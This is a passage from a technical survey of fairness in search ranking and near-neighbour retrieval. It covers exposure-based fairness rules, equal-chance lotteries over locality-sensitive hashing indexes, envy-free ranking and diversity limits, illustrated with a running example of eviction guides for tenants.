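"Equity of Attention" tested its method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as a measure of relevance and repeating one search 20,000 times. In the most extreme version, searchers looked only at the first result. Sorting by rating gave one listing all the attention, so unfairness rose with every search. When the method had no minimum for ranking quality, unfairness fell close to zero each time all the listings had appeared first, which took 1,728 searches in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong. With a minimum, unfairness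 sometimes began to rise again, partly because the program considered only 100 candidates at a time. In artificial data where relevance fell exponentially from one item to the next, a minimum of 50% prevented the program from changing the ranking at all.

The method therefore suits common queries with many results of similar relevance. If only three tenants a year send an unusual query, five guides can't each get a turn at the top of the results.

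### Computing a random ranking

Singh and Joachims reach a similar result without tracking past exposure. Their system chooses each results page at random, with probabilities that make every document's average exposure proportional to its relevance.

The difficulty is that there are so many possible pages. Ten documents can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and a computer would have to find a probability for each. Singh and Joachims get around this by noticing that average usefulness depends only on how often each document takes each rank. For ten documents that is a table of 100 probabilities, with a row for each document and a column for each rank. The computer chooses the table that maximises

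sum over documents and ranks of (probability of the document at that rank × its relevance × attention at that rank)

Each document's row must add up to 1 because every document gets a rank, and each rank's column must add up to 1 because every rank holds one document. The fairness rule, such as exposure in proportion to relevance, is one more condition. None of these formulas multiplies one unknown by another, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly.

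A table of probabilities isn't yet a page of results. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings, and a mixture of at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings is enough for N documents. That is 17 for the five eviction guides, but in this case five will do:

| Order of results | How often the system shows it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 37.2% |
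| B, C, D, E, A | 24.9% |
| C, D, E, A, B | 15.4% |
| D, E, A, B, C | 10.1% |
| E, A, B, C, D | 12.4% |

Guide A comes first in 37.2% of searches and last in 24.9%, and receives 22.5% of the exposure. The other four guides also get exposure proportional to their relevance. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the searcher's identity, so that someone who repeats a query gets the same results page.

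Total relevance weighted by exposure falls from 2.44 to 2.38, or about 2%. If tenants read only three results, it falls from 1.86 to 1.72, or about 7%. The drop is larger because D and E now get 35.5% of the exposure, whereas sorting by relevance would have given them none. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the mathematics to this case, where the page has fewer places than candidates.

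That 7% is a misleading measure of harm to tenants. When tenants read three results, sorting serves 60% of them, while proportional exposure serves between 75% and 89%, depending on which mixture of pages the system uses. D and E can get the same exposure from occasional appearances in first place or from more frequent appearances lower down, but the frequent appearances help more tenants because more of them see D and E. The usefulness formula gives both mixtures the same score because it depends only on exposure. Showing A, D and E every time would serve everyone, but proportionality rules that out.

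Singh and Joachims mainly tested their method on groups. They reused the example of the six job applicants, with slightly different scores. Sorting by score gave the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. Equalising the two groups' average exposure reduced the usefulness of the list by 0.4%, from 3.819 to 3.803, and making exposure proportional to relevance reduced it even less.

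Equal exposure for groups reduces usefulness only slightly here, and only because the applicants are so similar. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the equal-exposure rule would produce the same mixture of rankings, but usefulness, by the formula, would fall by more than a fifth. Proportional exposure takes account of the difference in scores. In a second test, on news articles from two sources, sorting already gave the sources almost proportional exposure, so the proportionality rule changed very little.

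Exposure can't always be made proportional to merit. Suppose a guide's merit is the share of tenants it serves. E then deserves 6.8% of the exposure, but even the last of five places gets 13.1%. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, deal with this by enforcing proportionality in only one direction. A less deserving document can get more exposure per unit of merit than a more deserving one, but not the other way around. A system that rotates A, B and C through the top three places, with D and E below them, meets this weaker rule.

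### Equal exposure for equal relevance

Diaz and colleagues propose a different principle, which they call equal expected exposure. For a given need, documents of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure. This equality applies only within a grade of relevance, and documents in higher grades still rank first.

One way to find the right exposure for each document is to imagine an ideal system that picks at random from all the rankings that put the grades in the correct order. Each document's exposure is then the average attention given to the positions its grade occupies. For example, if a human judge grades A, B and C "highly relevant" and D and E "relevant", A, B and C each get 24.1% of the exposure, and D and E each get 13.9%.

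The result depends heavily on how fine the grades are. With these two grades, C gets 74% more exposure than D, although its score is only 11% higher. If the judge gives all five guides the same grade, each gets 20% of the exposure. If every distinct score counts as its own grade, no two guides are equally relevant and plain sorting satisfies the principle. Proportionality avoids these jumps but requires precise scores, while equal expected exposure can work with the rough labels that human judges give. Diaz and colleagues warn that if a group of authors tends to get lower grades, their rule will give that group less exposure, and a designer may then want a different target.

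The principle also applies to each query separately, whereas Biega and colleagues total exposure across queries. Diaz and colleagues object that a system could then make up for a document's lack of exposure by showing it more often on the wrong searches. For example, the publisher of C might get too little exposure to tenants facing eviction and be compensated with exposure to people asking about rent deposits.

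Diaz and colleagues tested two ways of adding randomness to existing rankings. One ignored the scores and swapped documents at random. The other filled the ranking from the top, drawing each document from those left with a probability that depended on its score. On news searches and film recommendations, drawing by score kept results more relevant than random swapping did at every level of inequality in exposure. A designer who shuffles results without using the scores therefore gives up more relevance than necessary.

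They also trained ranking models on a collection of 10,000 web queries. Their score summarised how much relevance a system keeps as it spreads exposure more evenly. Models trained in the usual ways scored 0.229, and a model trained directly on expected exposure scored 0.238, a gain of 3.9%. The gain was larger when they grouped pages by PageRank and aimed for equal exposure between the groups. Models trained in the usual ways then scored 0.112 or less, and a model trained for that goal scored 0.178. A designer who wants to give obscure pages more exposure can therefore do much better by training for it than by randomising a finished system.

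The main public test of such methods was the Fair Ranking Track at TREC, the evaluation conference run by the US standards institute NIST. According to Zehlike and colleagues, the track began in 2019 with searches for academic papers and moved to Wikipedia in 2021. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which systems chose articles for volunteer editors to improve. Editors can't improve an article they never see, so exposure affects what the encyclopedia later contains.

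Because Wikipedia's coverage is itself biased, the organisers set the target for exposure halfway between the mix of regions and genders among the relevant articles and a mix based on world population and equal numbers of men and women. In the task with one list per query, a system's score was its relevance multiplied by its fairness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best entry scored 0.72 for relevance and 0.50 for fairness (0.363 combined), and the runner-up scored 0.60 and 0.52 (0.325 combined). Among the top nine entries, fairness ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52, but relevance ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The best entry therefore won by finding more relevant articles, though its lead was small enough that it could be partly due to luck. The following year, another group used the track's 2021 data to examine an assumption behind most of these methods, that a system's relevance scores measure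 how much exposure documents deserve.

### Whether relevance is merit

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega point out in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) that researchers developed the concept of relevance to make result lists useful to searchers. Fair-ranking researchers, including Biega in 2018, later used it to decide how much exposure publishers or job seekers deserve, and the three suspect that this was "a choice of convenience".

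One of their questions is whose value counts. An employer may value a candidate who will stay for years, while the candidate values being seen by employers who are likely to hire her. A single relevance score can't represent both. In the eviction search, relevance is at least a reasonable basis for dividing attention, because publishers presumably want to reach the people their guides help.

A second problem is measuring relevance. Systems often infer it from clicks, which depend on position, and correct for position with a model of how people browse. Balagopalan and colleagues list five conditions that the resulting estimates should meet before anyone uses them to allocate exposure. They tested these conditions with simulated clicks on three collections of 50,000 items, two artificial and one built from a single query in the TREC data.

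| Condition | What it requires | Result on all three collections |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | More relevant items get higher estimates | Met |
| Consistency | Estimates settle as training continues | Met |
| Stability | Repeated runs give similar estimates | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios between estimates match the true ratios | Met for groups, failed for single items |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased estimate | Failed |

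Proportionality depends on ratios, so the failure of comparability is the most damaging. If the estimates put items in the wrong order, the ratios between them must be wrong too. When the researchers compared the estimated order of single items with the true order, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. All three fell below the 0.3 they had set as a pass.

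The test was harsh in some ways, though. The true labels were coarse, with thousands of ties, which lowers any such correlation. This coarseness also helps explain why availability failed. Every item had an estimate, but smooth estimates can't have the same distribution as a few fixed grades.

The errors also barely changed the overall fairness scores. On the TREC data, the ratio of exposure per unit of relevance between two groups was 0.942 using true relevance and 0.953 using the estimates. The gap between the two scores grew in some artificial cases where one group was much larger than the other, and some systems then looked fairer than they were. Click-based estimates are probably more reliable for comparing large groups of publishers than for deciding how much exposure one guide deserves.

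A proportional rule can make rankings less fair if the relevance estimates are biased against a group. Singh and Joachims showed this in 2019 with artificial documents whose relevance was the sum of two features. They set the second feature to zero for documents from a minority group, so a model that relied on it underestimated their relevance. They then applied their earlier method, which takes the estimates as given. The more weight they put on fairness, the less fair the rankings became, because the method matched exposure to the biased estimates. A system that learned relevance and fairness together learned to ignore the faulty feature.

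That remedy works only if the system has true relevance scores to learn from. If the human judges are also biased, or the only evidence is clicks, the system can't detect the error. Suppose E should score 0.85, but the model scores it 0.70 because it was trained on legal prose. Proportionality then gives E 17.5% of the exposure instead of 20.5%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention, whatever the scores, when a designer suspects bias and can't confidently correct it.

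*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) handles uncertainty about the scores more directly. A document's chance of appearing in the top k should be at least its chance of belonging among the best k, or at least a chosen fraction of that chance. If the system estimates a 45% chance that B is better than A, the full rule puts B first in at least 45% of searches. The computation again uses a table of rank probabilities. The paper also reports a trial in a system that recommended papers at a 2020 conference.

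This seems a better reason for alternating A and B than the claim that a result with a score of 0.88 deserves 0.88 units of attention. But it requires the system to estimate its own uncertainty accurately, and systems that answer rare queries poorly may also estimate their uncertainty poorly.

### Scores without a natural zero

Proportionality also assumes that zero on the scale means no merit. Ratios only make sense on a scale with a natural zero, such as salary. Celsius has no natural zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

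If relevance is the share of searchers who find a document useful, it has a natural zero. The scores in the eviction example lack one because they are one minus distance, so their zero point depends on the geometry of the embeddings rather than on what tenants need. The formula would give document F 0.55 even though it is off topic.

Singh and Joachims (2019) let the designer define merit as relevance, its square or its square root. A designer could also rescale the scores, or measure how far inside the limit r = 0.35 each guide falls. All these choices keep the guides in the same order.

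| Definition of merit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (1 − distance) | 22.5% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Relevance squared | 25.1% | 24.0% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Square root of relevance | 21.2% | 21.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| Halfway between relevance and 1 | 21.1% | 20.9% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| 0.35 − distance | 33.3% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

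E's fair share ranges from 6.7% to 18.9%, depending on the row. The last row is impossible on a page of five results, because A and B together would need 64% of the exposure and the top two places get only 55%. A publisher who complains about its share can reasonably ask why the designer chose one row over another, and the designer can't justify that choice just by saying that exposure should be in proportion to relevance.

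It is also unclear whether exposure or clicks should be proportional to relevance. In the simple model Singh and Joachims use, the chance of a click is exposure multiplied by relevance. If exposure is proportional to relevance, clicks are proportional to the square of relevance, so A, which is 29% more relevant than E, gets 65% more clicks. To make each guide's clicks proportional to its relevance, the system would have to give all five the same exposure.

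### Envy between publishers

In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) abandon the link between relevance and exposure, which Joachims had helped popularize. They object that nobody has justified any particular version of the link, and show that a proportional ranking can still treat an item badly.

Their counterexample has two searchers and two items, and each searcher sees only one item. The numbers are each item's relevance to each searcher.

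| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Searcher 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.7 |

There are two units of exposure to share, so proportionality gives item 1 a total of 1.3 and item 2 0.7. The most useful way to do this is to always show item 1 to searcher 1, and to show searcher 2 item 1 in 30% of cases and item 2 in 70%. Saito and Joachims then calculate each item's impact, which is its exposure to each searcher multiplied by its relevance to that searcher. Item 2's impact is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

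This result could be considered unfair to item 2 for two reasons. Its impact would have been higher, at 0.35, if the system had picked items by tossing a coin, and higher still, at 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42, if it had swapped places with item 1. In fair-division economics, one party envies another if it would prefer the other's share to its own, so item 2 envies item 1. The proportional rule allows this because it counts all exposure as equal, and item 2 got exposure only from searcher 2, who also gave some to item 1.

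The problem can be much worse in larger markets. Saito and Joachims prove that in some markets with n searchers and n items, the worst-placed item's envy grows linearly with n. In the market they construct for the proof, with 100 of each, that item gets at most 4% of the impact that random ranking would give it, and would do at least 50 times better with the best-placed item's share. The proof does not show how common such markets are.

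Their alternative requires that no item would gain impact by swapping its exposure with another's, and that every item does at least as well as it would under random ranking. To meet these requirements, the system maximises the product of the items' impacts instead of the usual sum. One item with no impact would make the whole product zero, so the system can't leave any item without impact. In the example, it shows item 1 to searcher 1 and item 2 to searcher 2. The impacts are 0.8 and 0.4, and neither item would gain from a swap. Total usefulness is 1.20, compared with 1.23 under proportionality and 1.30 under sorting.

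The guarantee is exact when only the top result counts. On longer pages it is approximate, and it requires each item to have several very similar alternatives that appeal to the same searchers. This is more plausible in a big market than in a search with six documents.

Saito and Joachims also ran simulations with 100 searchers and 50 items. When a few items were very popular, sorting left 80% of items more than 10% worse off than random ranking would have, and proportional exposure did the same to 40%. Maximising the product left no item substantially worse off, but it reduced usefulness to searchers more as popularity became more unequal. A compromise, which gives more weight to items with more merit, cut envy by over 40% compared with proportional exposure and reduced usefulness to searchers by at most about 4%. On a real collection of labelled web pages, the compromise produced more envy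 than proportional exposure but was slightly more useful.

Measuring impact is an improvement for the eviction guides. The publisher of D gains little when tenants in private housing see its guide, yet the proportional rule counts their attention towards D's 18%. If the system could tell which tenants live in public housing, it could show D mainly to them, which would be better for both tenants and publishers.

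The example assumes that it can't tell, so everyone who sends the query gets the same mixture of pages. A guide's impact is then its relevance multiplied by its total exposure. Any guide would have more impact with the share of a guide that gets more exposure, which the theory calls envy, and the only way to remove envy is to give them all the same exposure. Maximising the product of the guides' impacts also gives each guide 20%. A guide that helped one tenant in a hundred would be entitled to as much exposure as A, so the designer would first have to decide which documents are good enough to get any.

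## An equal chance for every result that is near enough

Fair near neighbour search uses distance to decide which documents are good enough. The designer chooses a distance r, treats every document within r of the query as an acceptable answer, and gives all of them the same chance of appearing:

chance of a document = 1 ÷ n(q, r) if it lies within r of the query, and 0 otherwise

Here n(q, r) is the number of documents within distance r of the query q. With r = 0.35, five guides are within that distance of the eviction query, so A to E each have a 20% chance and F has none.

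*Near Neighbor* (Har-Peled and Mahabadi, 2019) and *Fair Near Neighbor Search* (Aumüller, Pagh and Silvestri, 2019) proposed this rule independently. Har-Peled and Mahabadi treat it as a form of individual fairness, while Aumüller, Pagh and Silvestri describe it as equal opportunity. Both papers address the unintended advantage that an index can give some documents because of how it stores and finds them.

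A system following the rule returns one document at a time, and it can fill a page by drawing until it has enough different ones. The stricter version of the rule also requires each search to be independent of earlier ones. Suppose the system shuffles its whole collection once and always returns whichever near document comes first in the shuffled order. Every near document had an equal chance before the shuffle, but afterwards the system returns the same one every time someone sends the same query. This is unfair to the others, so the system should make a new draw for each search.

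### The lottery for the tenants

On a page of three results, each guide appears in 60% of searches. Only D and E don't cover general procedure, so any three guides include at least one of A, B and C. The 60% of tenants who need general procedure therefore always find an answer, and the others find theirs 60% of the time:

share served = 60% + 0.6 × 25% + 0.6 × 15% = 84%

Relevance weighted by exposure falls about 8%, from 1.86 to 1.71. Proportional exposure lowers it by 7% and serves between 75% and 89%. The two rules do about equally well here because the five guides have similar relevance scores.

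The benefit to tenants depends heavily on how many results they read.

| Results read | Served by sorting | Served by the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 85% | 92% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When the page shows only one result, the lottery makes things worse, because it shows D or E in 40% of searches and most of the tenants who see them needed something else. An equal chance for publishers is much easier to justify on a page with room for several answers.

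Even on a page of three, always showing A, D and E helps tenants more than the lottery does. It serves everyone and gives almost the same exposure-weighted relevance, 1.70. But to choose those three, the designer has to know which tenants each guide serves, whereas the lottery needs only the distances and also gives B and C some readers.

Some tenants still miss out, but now by chance. A tenant in public housing has a 40% chance of not seeing D. If she searches again and the system makes a new draw, her chance of having seen it at least once rises from 60% to 84%. A second search wouldn't help if the system tied the draw to her identity, as Singh and Joachims suggest for keeping results stable. Even with a new draw each time, she has to realise that she needs to search again.

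### Locality-sensitive hashing

The obvious way to run the lottery is to find every document within r and pick one at random. That is quick for five guides but slow for a popular query with a hundred thousand near documents. Large systems usually rely on an approximate index, which checks only part of the collection. Locality-sensitive hashing is the approach with the strongest theoretical guarantees. It sorts documents into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together. One common version works like this:

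1. The system draws a line in a random direction through the space of embeddings and cuts it into intervals of equal length. Each document falls into one interval, depending on its position along the line. Close documents usually share an interval, and distant ones sometimes do by accident.
2. The system repeats this with several lines, say eight, and puts two documents in the same bucket only if they share an interval on all eight.
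3. It builds many tables of buckets in this way, say 100, each with new random lines.
4. When a query arrives, the system works out which bucket the query falls into in each table. It then looks only at the documents in those buckets and measures their actual distances.

Suppose a close document shares an interval with the query on 90% of lines, a slightly further one on 80%, and an off-topic one on 50%. Their chances of sharing an interval with the query on all eight lines are 43%, 17% and 0.4% respectively. Across 100 tables, the close document appears in about 43 of the query's buckets and the further one in about 17, so the system is almost certain to find both. The off-topic document will usually appear in none.

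The same arithmetic makes the index unfair. If the system picks one of the query's buckets at random and then picks a document from it, the closest document has about two and a half times as many chances of being picked as the slightly further one, even though both are near enough.

### How the repair makes the chances equal

Har-Peled and Mahabadi correct for this by sometimes rejecting documents that appear in many buckets:

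1. Pick one of the query's buckets, with a chance proportional to its size.
2. Pick a document from that bucket at random.
3. Count how many of the query's buckets contain the document, and call this number d.
4. Return the document with probability 1/d. Otherwise, start again.

Suppose the eviction query falls into three buckets. The first contains A, B and C, the second A, B and D, and the third A and E. Picking a bucket with probability proportional to its size, and then a document from it uniformly at random, gives each of the eight entries a 1/8 chance.

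| Guide | Buckets containing it (d) | Chance of a pick | Chance of keeping it | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| B | 2 | 2/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| E | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |

The number d cancels out in every row, as it would for any arrangement of buckets. Five rounds in eight produce a result, and the system repeats the others, so each guide has a one-in-five chance overall. If F had landed in the third bucket, the system would measure its distance, discard it and draw again. Each guide's chance per round would then be 1/9, and the final chances would still be equal.

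Without the repair, a system that picks a bucket at random and then a document from it would return A in 39% of searches, B in 22%, E in 17%, and C and D in 11% each. E is the furthest of the five but appears more often than C and D because it shares its bucket with only one other document. So the standard method can't guarantee that closer documents are more likely to appear.

Counting d exactly means checking all of the query's buckets, which can be slow. A shortcut is to look in random buckets until one of them contains the document, then divide the number of looks by the total number of buckets. B is in two of the three buckets, so finding it takes 1.5 looks on average, and 1.5 ÷ 3 is the 1/2 used in the fourth step. A single run can give a number above 1, which can't be a probability, so the full method scales all the numbers down and takes a few more rounds as a result.

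### What the experiments found

The two groups later combined their work. Aumüller, Har-Peled and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling a Near Neighbor in High Dimensions*, tested the repair on five collections: film ratings, music listeners, handwritten digits, image features and word embeddings. They chose 50 queries from each collection and ran each query 100 times for every near item the index found. If those items all had an equal chance of being returned, each should appear about 100 times.

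The music data came from Last.FM, and the task was to find listeners with similar favourite artists. In five queries examined more closely, fair sampling returned each listener between 92 and 108 times. Standard sampling returned the less similar listeners about 60 times on average and the most similar ones up to 360 times, nearly six times as often, even though all of them had passed the same threshold.

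*Sampling Near Neighbors in Search for Fairness*, a shorter account of the research, reports that making the lottery perfectly equal on the handwritten digits would require moving about 4% of the draws to different items when the system counts d exactly, and 8% when it estimates d.

The fair methods were about ten times slower than standard sampling. Their speed advantage over listing every near item is less clear. In the full paper, listing took only two to three times as long as the exact fair method, while the shorter account reports a speed-up of more than a hundred times. For a query with a few dozen near documents, a designer could probably list them all and pick one at random.

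These experiments measured how even the draws were, not whether people found the results useful. They show that an index can skew the draws by a large factor on real data, and that a designer can remove most of the skew.

### When approximate distance breaks the lottery

A system can save time by accepting items slightly beyond r. Aumüller, Pagh and Silvestri warned in 2019 that this weakens the guarantee, because two items at the same distance from the query can then have very different chances of being returned. The 2021 paper includes a constructed example in which a closer item is far less likely to be returned than a more distant one.

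Each item in the case is a set of numbers between 1 and 30, and the query is the set of all 30. Similarity is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of elements in either. Z contains 27 of the numbers, so its similarity to the query is 0.9. Y contains 18, for a similarity of 0.6, and X contains 15, for a similarity of 0.5. The collection also contains 987 near-copies of Y, each made by removing one, two or three of its numbers. The system's target similarity is 0.9, but it accepts anything down to 0.5 and picks at random from the acceptable items it finds.

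X came up more than 50 times as often as Y, although Y is more similar to the query. When the index finds Y, it tends to find many of its near-copies too, and the chance of being returned is split among them. X has few close neighbours, so when the index finds it, there are far fewer other results that could be returned instead.

A publisher could exploit this by surrounding a rival's page with near-copies. Under the exact rule, copies within r reduce every result's chance equally, but under the approximate rule they can reduce the chance of one chosen target. Aumüller and colleagues did not see this effect in their real collections. They also concede that X might be the better result if the aim is to show a good range of what is available, since X differs from everything else.

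The system can avoid the problem by discarding any item it draws beyond the limit r and drawing again. This takes longer when many items lie just outside the limit, and the paper advises designers to check their own data before choosing how much approximation to allow.

### Why prefer a random near result to the nearest?

Aumüller and colleagues accept that favouring closer items is usually good, but they describe cases where it isn't. The measurements may be noisy, or the nearest item may be an unrepresentative outlier. This reasoning applies well to A and B, whose distances differ by only 0.02, but less well to A and E, which differ by 0.20, unless the system's estimates are very poor.

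Another reason to choose at random is to offer more varied perspectives. A newspaper's recommendation system normally picks the articles closest to a reader's profile. A random draw from all the articles near enough to that profile could offer some on the same topic that fit the reader's existing views less closely.

However, a draw can only reflect the mix of documents within r. The eviction example favors the lottery because D and E are two of the five near guides. Suppose instead that the collection has 95 near guides to general procedure and five to public housing. A random page of three would include a public housing guide in only 14% of searches, although a quarter of the tenants need one. When publishers write mostly for the majority, giving every document an equal chance reproduces that imbalance.

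The remaining reasons concern privacy and auditing more than results pages. Returning a random near item makes it harder for an outsider to work out what someone searched for. Auditors can also draw a random sample of people with similar records from a database and check whether an institution treated them differently.

The paper calls the principle a starting point for discussion and suggests that a recommendation system might need a weighted lottery in which closer items are more likely to appear. It also says that the principle relies on the "what you see is what you get" assumption, that distances between embeddings roughly match differences in true merit.

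### Why should closeness stop mattering inside r?

Suppose a sixth guide, G, lies at distance 0.36, outside the limit. Its chance is zero, while E, only 0.06 closer to the query, has a 20% chance. A is 0.20 closer than E but has the same chance. A small difference in distance can therefore matter more than a large one if it crosses the limit.

This is awkward for a rule that claims to treat similar items similarly. Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness with a formal condition, which *FairExpand* (2025) sets out:

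difference in treatment ≤ L × difference between the individuals

L is a fixed number that limits how quickly treatment can change. If documents are compared by their distance from the query, the lottery violates this condition at r. A document inside r gets a full share and one outside gets nothing, however small the difference in their distances, so no value of L works.

Sorting has the same fault at every rank, because attention drops from each rank to the next, while the lottery has it only at distance r. A sharp limit would also be reasonable if documents stopped being useful at about that distance, much as a form is either valid in the tenant's state or not. More often, usefulness probably declines gradually.

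A weighted lottery lets closeness count within r. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) used one called Plackett–Luce sampling to choose source documents for AI-written answers. It fills the list from the top, like the score-based draws that Diaz and colleagues tested, with chances proportional to each document's weight. A setting called alpha controls the randomness. If each guide's weight is its relevance raised to the power alpha, the chances of first place are as follows:

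| Alpha | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| 8 | 39.6% | 33.1% | 15.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

At zero this is the equal lottery, and at very high values it is the same as sorting.

The limit is needed because there are too many far documents for the weights alone to keep them out of first place. With alpha at 8 and F in the draw, F would come first in less than 1% of searches, but if there were a thousand documents like F, one of them would come first in 88%.

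A designer could instead use weights that fall smoothly to zero at r, such as r minus the distance. G would still get nothing, but a guide just inside the limit would now get almost nothing too, so there would be no sudden drop at r. Tenants who need D or E would be worse off. On a page of three, D would appear in 38% of searches and E in 28%, and the share of tenants served would fall from 84% to about 74%. The sudden drop is a defect, but this fix again favours the closest guides, which are the most alike.

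### When distance misrepresents merit

An equal lottery handles wrong distances better than proportional exposure does, because an error that leaves a result inside the limit doesn't change that result's chance of being picked. If the model places E at 0.30 when it should be at 0.15, E still has a 20% chance.

A small error near the limit can exclude a result entirely. If the model were slightly worse at handling plain language and placed E at 0.36, E would be left out of the draw and its readers would have no chance of an answer. The share of tenants served would fall to 79%.

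The limit can also affect searchers differently. All six retrieval models in the dialect test described earlier did worse on queries in African American Language. Suppose a tenant's wording adds 0.10 to every distance. The sorted order stays the same, but in the lottery D's distance rises to 0.38 and E's to 0.40, so only A, B and C remain within r. This tenant gets the same page as under sorting, while tenants whose wording suits the model get the benefits of the lottery.

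A lottery that gives documents equal chances within each query can still give them unequal exposure across queries. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes "hubs", documents so central among the embeddings that they are close to many unrelated queries. Most other documents rarely appear in any list of near neighbours, and the imbalance grows with the number of dimensions. A vague page called "Know your rights" that lies within r of 50 queries could get 50 times the exposure of a specialised guide that lies within r of one, even if the guide is much more useful.

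The index may also miss near documents, whether or not it uses hashing. *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search* (Mahdizadeh Shahri, Prammer and colleagues, 2026) tested HNSW, a widely used index that follows links between similar items. On a collection of word embeddings from Twitter, HNSW found 87% of the true nearest neighbours on average, which met its target. But it found 99% in one region of the collection and only 21% in another. More than 92% of the words in the first region were in Latin script, and more than 90% of those in the second were Arabic.

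The gap persisted with a different embedding model and with IVFFlat, an index that searches clusters. The test used single words, so the gap could be larger or smaller for full queries and documents. Still, drawing equally from the 21% of items that an index finds doesn't give every item within r an equal chance.

Searching harder everywhere narrows the gap but slows the system. Mahdizadeh Shahri and colleagues instead search harder where the index does badly and less hard where it does well. At the same overall speed, this raised average recall, the share of true neighbours found, by 11–93%. This seems sensible to do before running any lottery, since it helps searchers as well as publishers.

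Some documents may have practically no chance of being found, however close they are to the query. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) found that replacing old items with new ones can leave some items with no links leading to them, so later searches miss these items unless a search happens to start from them.

Another approach is to build uncertainty about distance into the index. In *Distributional Approximate Nearest Neighbour Search for Uncertainty-Aware Retrieval*, Jeunen (2026) stores several slightly different embeddings for each item and spreads them more widely when the system has little data about it. An obscure item just outside the usual cut-off can then be retrieved through one of its embeddings, while popular items stay almost where they were.

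Jeunen tested this on ratings of 84,428 films. When the system retrieved 1,000 candidates per user, the share of films on at least one user's list rose from 23.5% to 63.0%. The chance that a list contained a film the user had rated but the test had hidden from the system fell by only 0.4 percentage points. For the same amount of change to the lists, the method also kept more of these hidden films than adding random films did.

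But the gain depended on those very long lists. With ten films per user, coverage was 6.0%, slightly below the ordinary index's 6.2%. Obscure films got into the candidate pool, but a later ranking stage would still have to put them where people could see them. The test also estimated uncertainty from only the number of ratings, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a better measure.

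### One chance per page or per publisher

The equal lottery gives each page the same chance, so a publisher can improve its odds by posting copies. A designer could instead give each publisher one chance. In the last step of the repair, the system would keep a page with probability 1/(d × p), where p is the number of near pages from the same publisher. If A's publisher posted three reworded copies, its four pages would share a one-in-five chance.

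Recent work on vector search (search by embeddings) has mostly used fixed limits instead of lotteries. Since 2019, Google has shown at most two pages from the same site on most results pages. Search systems usually apply such a limit by retrieving a long list of candidates and then removing the surplus. Anand, Indyk and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Diverse Similarity Search*, build the limit into the index so that the search skips the surplus. In a test that filled 100 advertising slots with at most ten ads per seller, this cut the search time from more than 8 milliseconds to about 1.5, both at 95% recall.

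A stricter version requires every result to come from a different seller or site. *Fast Diverse Nearest Neighbor Search* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized method that does this with less computation. To find k results, it makes many small collections, including each seller in a given collection with probability 1/k, and finds the nearest item in each. A seller whose products always lie just behind a rival's will come first in some collections that leave the rival out. The extra computation compared with an ordinary search grows roughly as k log k, whereas the earlier method for general distances needed k².

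Other designers want a fixed number of results from each group. *Multi-Attribute Group Fairness in k-NN Queries on Vector Databases* (On, Schieber and Basu Roy, 2026) presents a method for finding the closest results that meet exact quotas, such as three men, three women and two non-binary people among eight pictures. The method is efficient for quotas on one or two attributes, such as gender and age. With three or more attributes, even deciding whether any set of results meets all the quotas is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

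Unlike the lottery, these systems look for the closest set that meets the limits, so a document just outside that set can be left out every time. Anand and colleagues also offer a version that starts from a radius, as the lottery does, but picks the most varied results within that radius instead of drawing at random.

The effect of any such limit depends on the labels. If each of the five eviction guides comes from a different publisher, tenants still see A, B and C under a limit of one page per publisher. If the labels describe the kind of tenant each guide serves, the closest set with three different labels is A, D and E. The system then answers everyone, provided someone has labelled the guides correctly.

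## Relevance and coverage

Most collections don't label guides by the kind of tenant they serve, but a system can often still select A, D and E by comparing how similar the guides are. The goal is a result list with good coverage, meaning that it serves many of the different needs or viewpoints behind the query. Coverage of a collection is the share of its documents that people can find with some reasonable query. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance if it always shows A, D and E and leaves B and C to be found through other queries.

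### Why the closest results repeat each other

Two texts that are both close to a query can't be very far from each other. A and B lie at angles of about 26 and 28 degrees from the eviction query, so they are at most 54 degrees apart, and their similarity (one minus their distance) is at least 0.58. D and E are about 44 and 46 degrees from the query, so they could be almost at right angles, with a similarity near zero. Repetition is therefore most likely at the top of a list sorted by distance, which is the part people read.

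Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple remedy in 1998, called maximal marginal relevance. The system builds the list one document at a time. At each step it picks the document with the highest value of

λ × similarity to the query − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar document already picked

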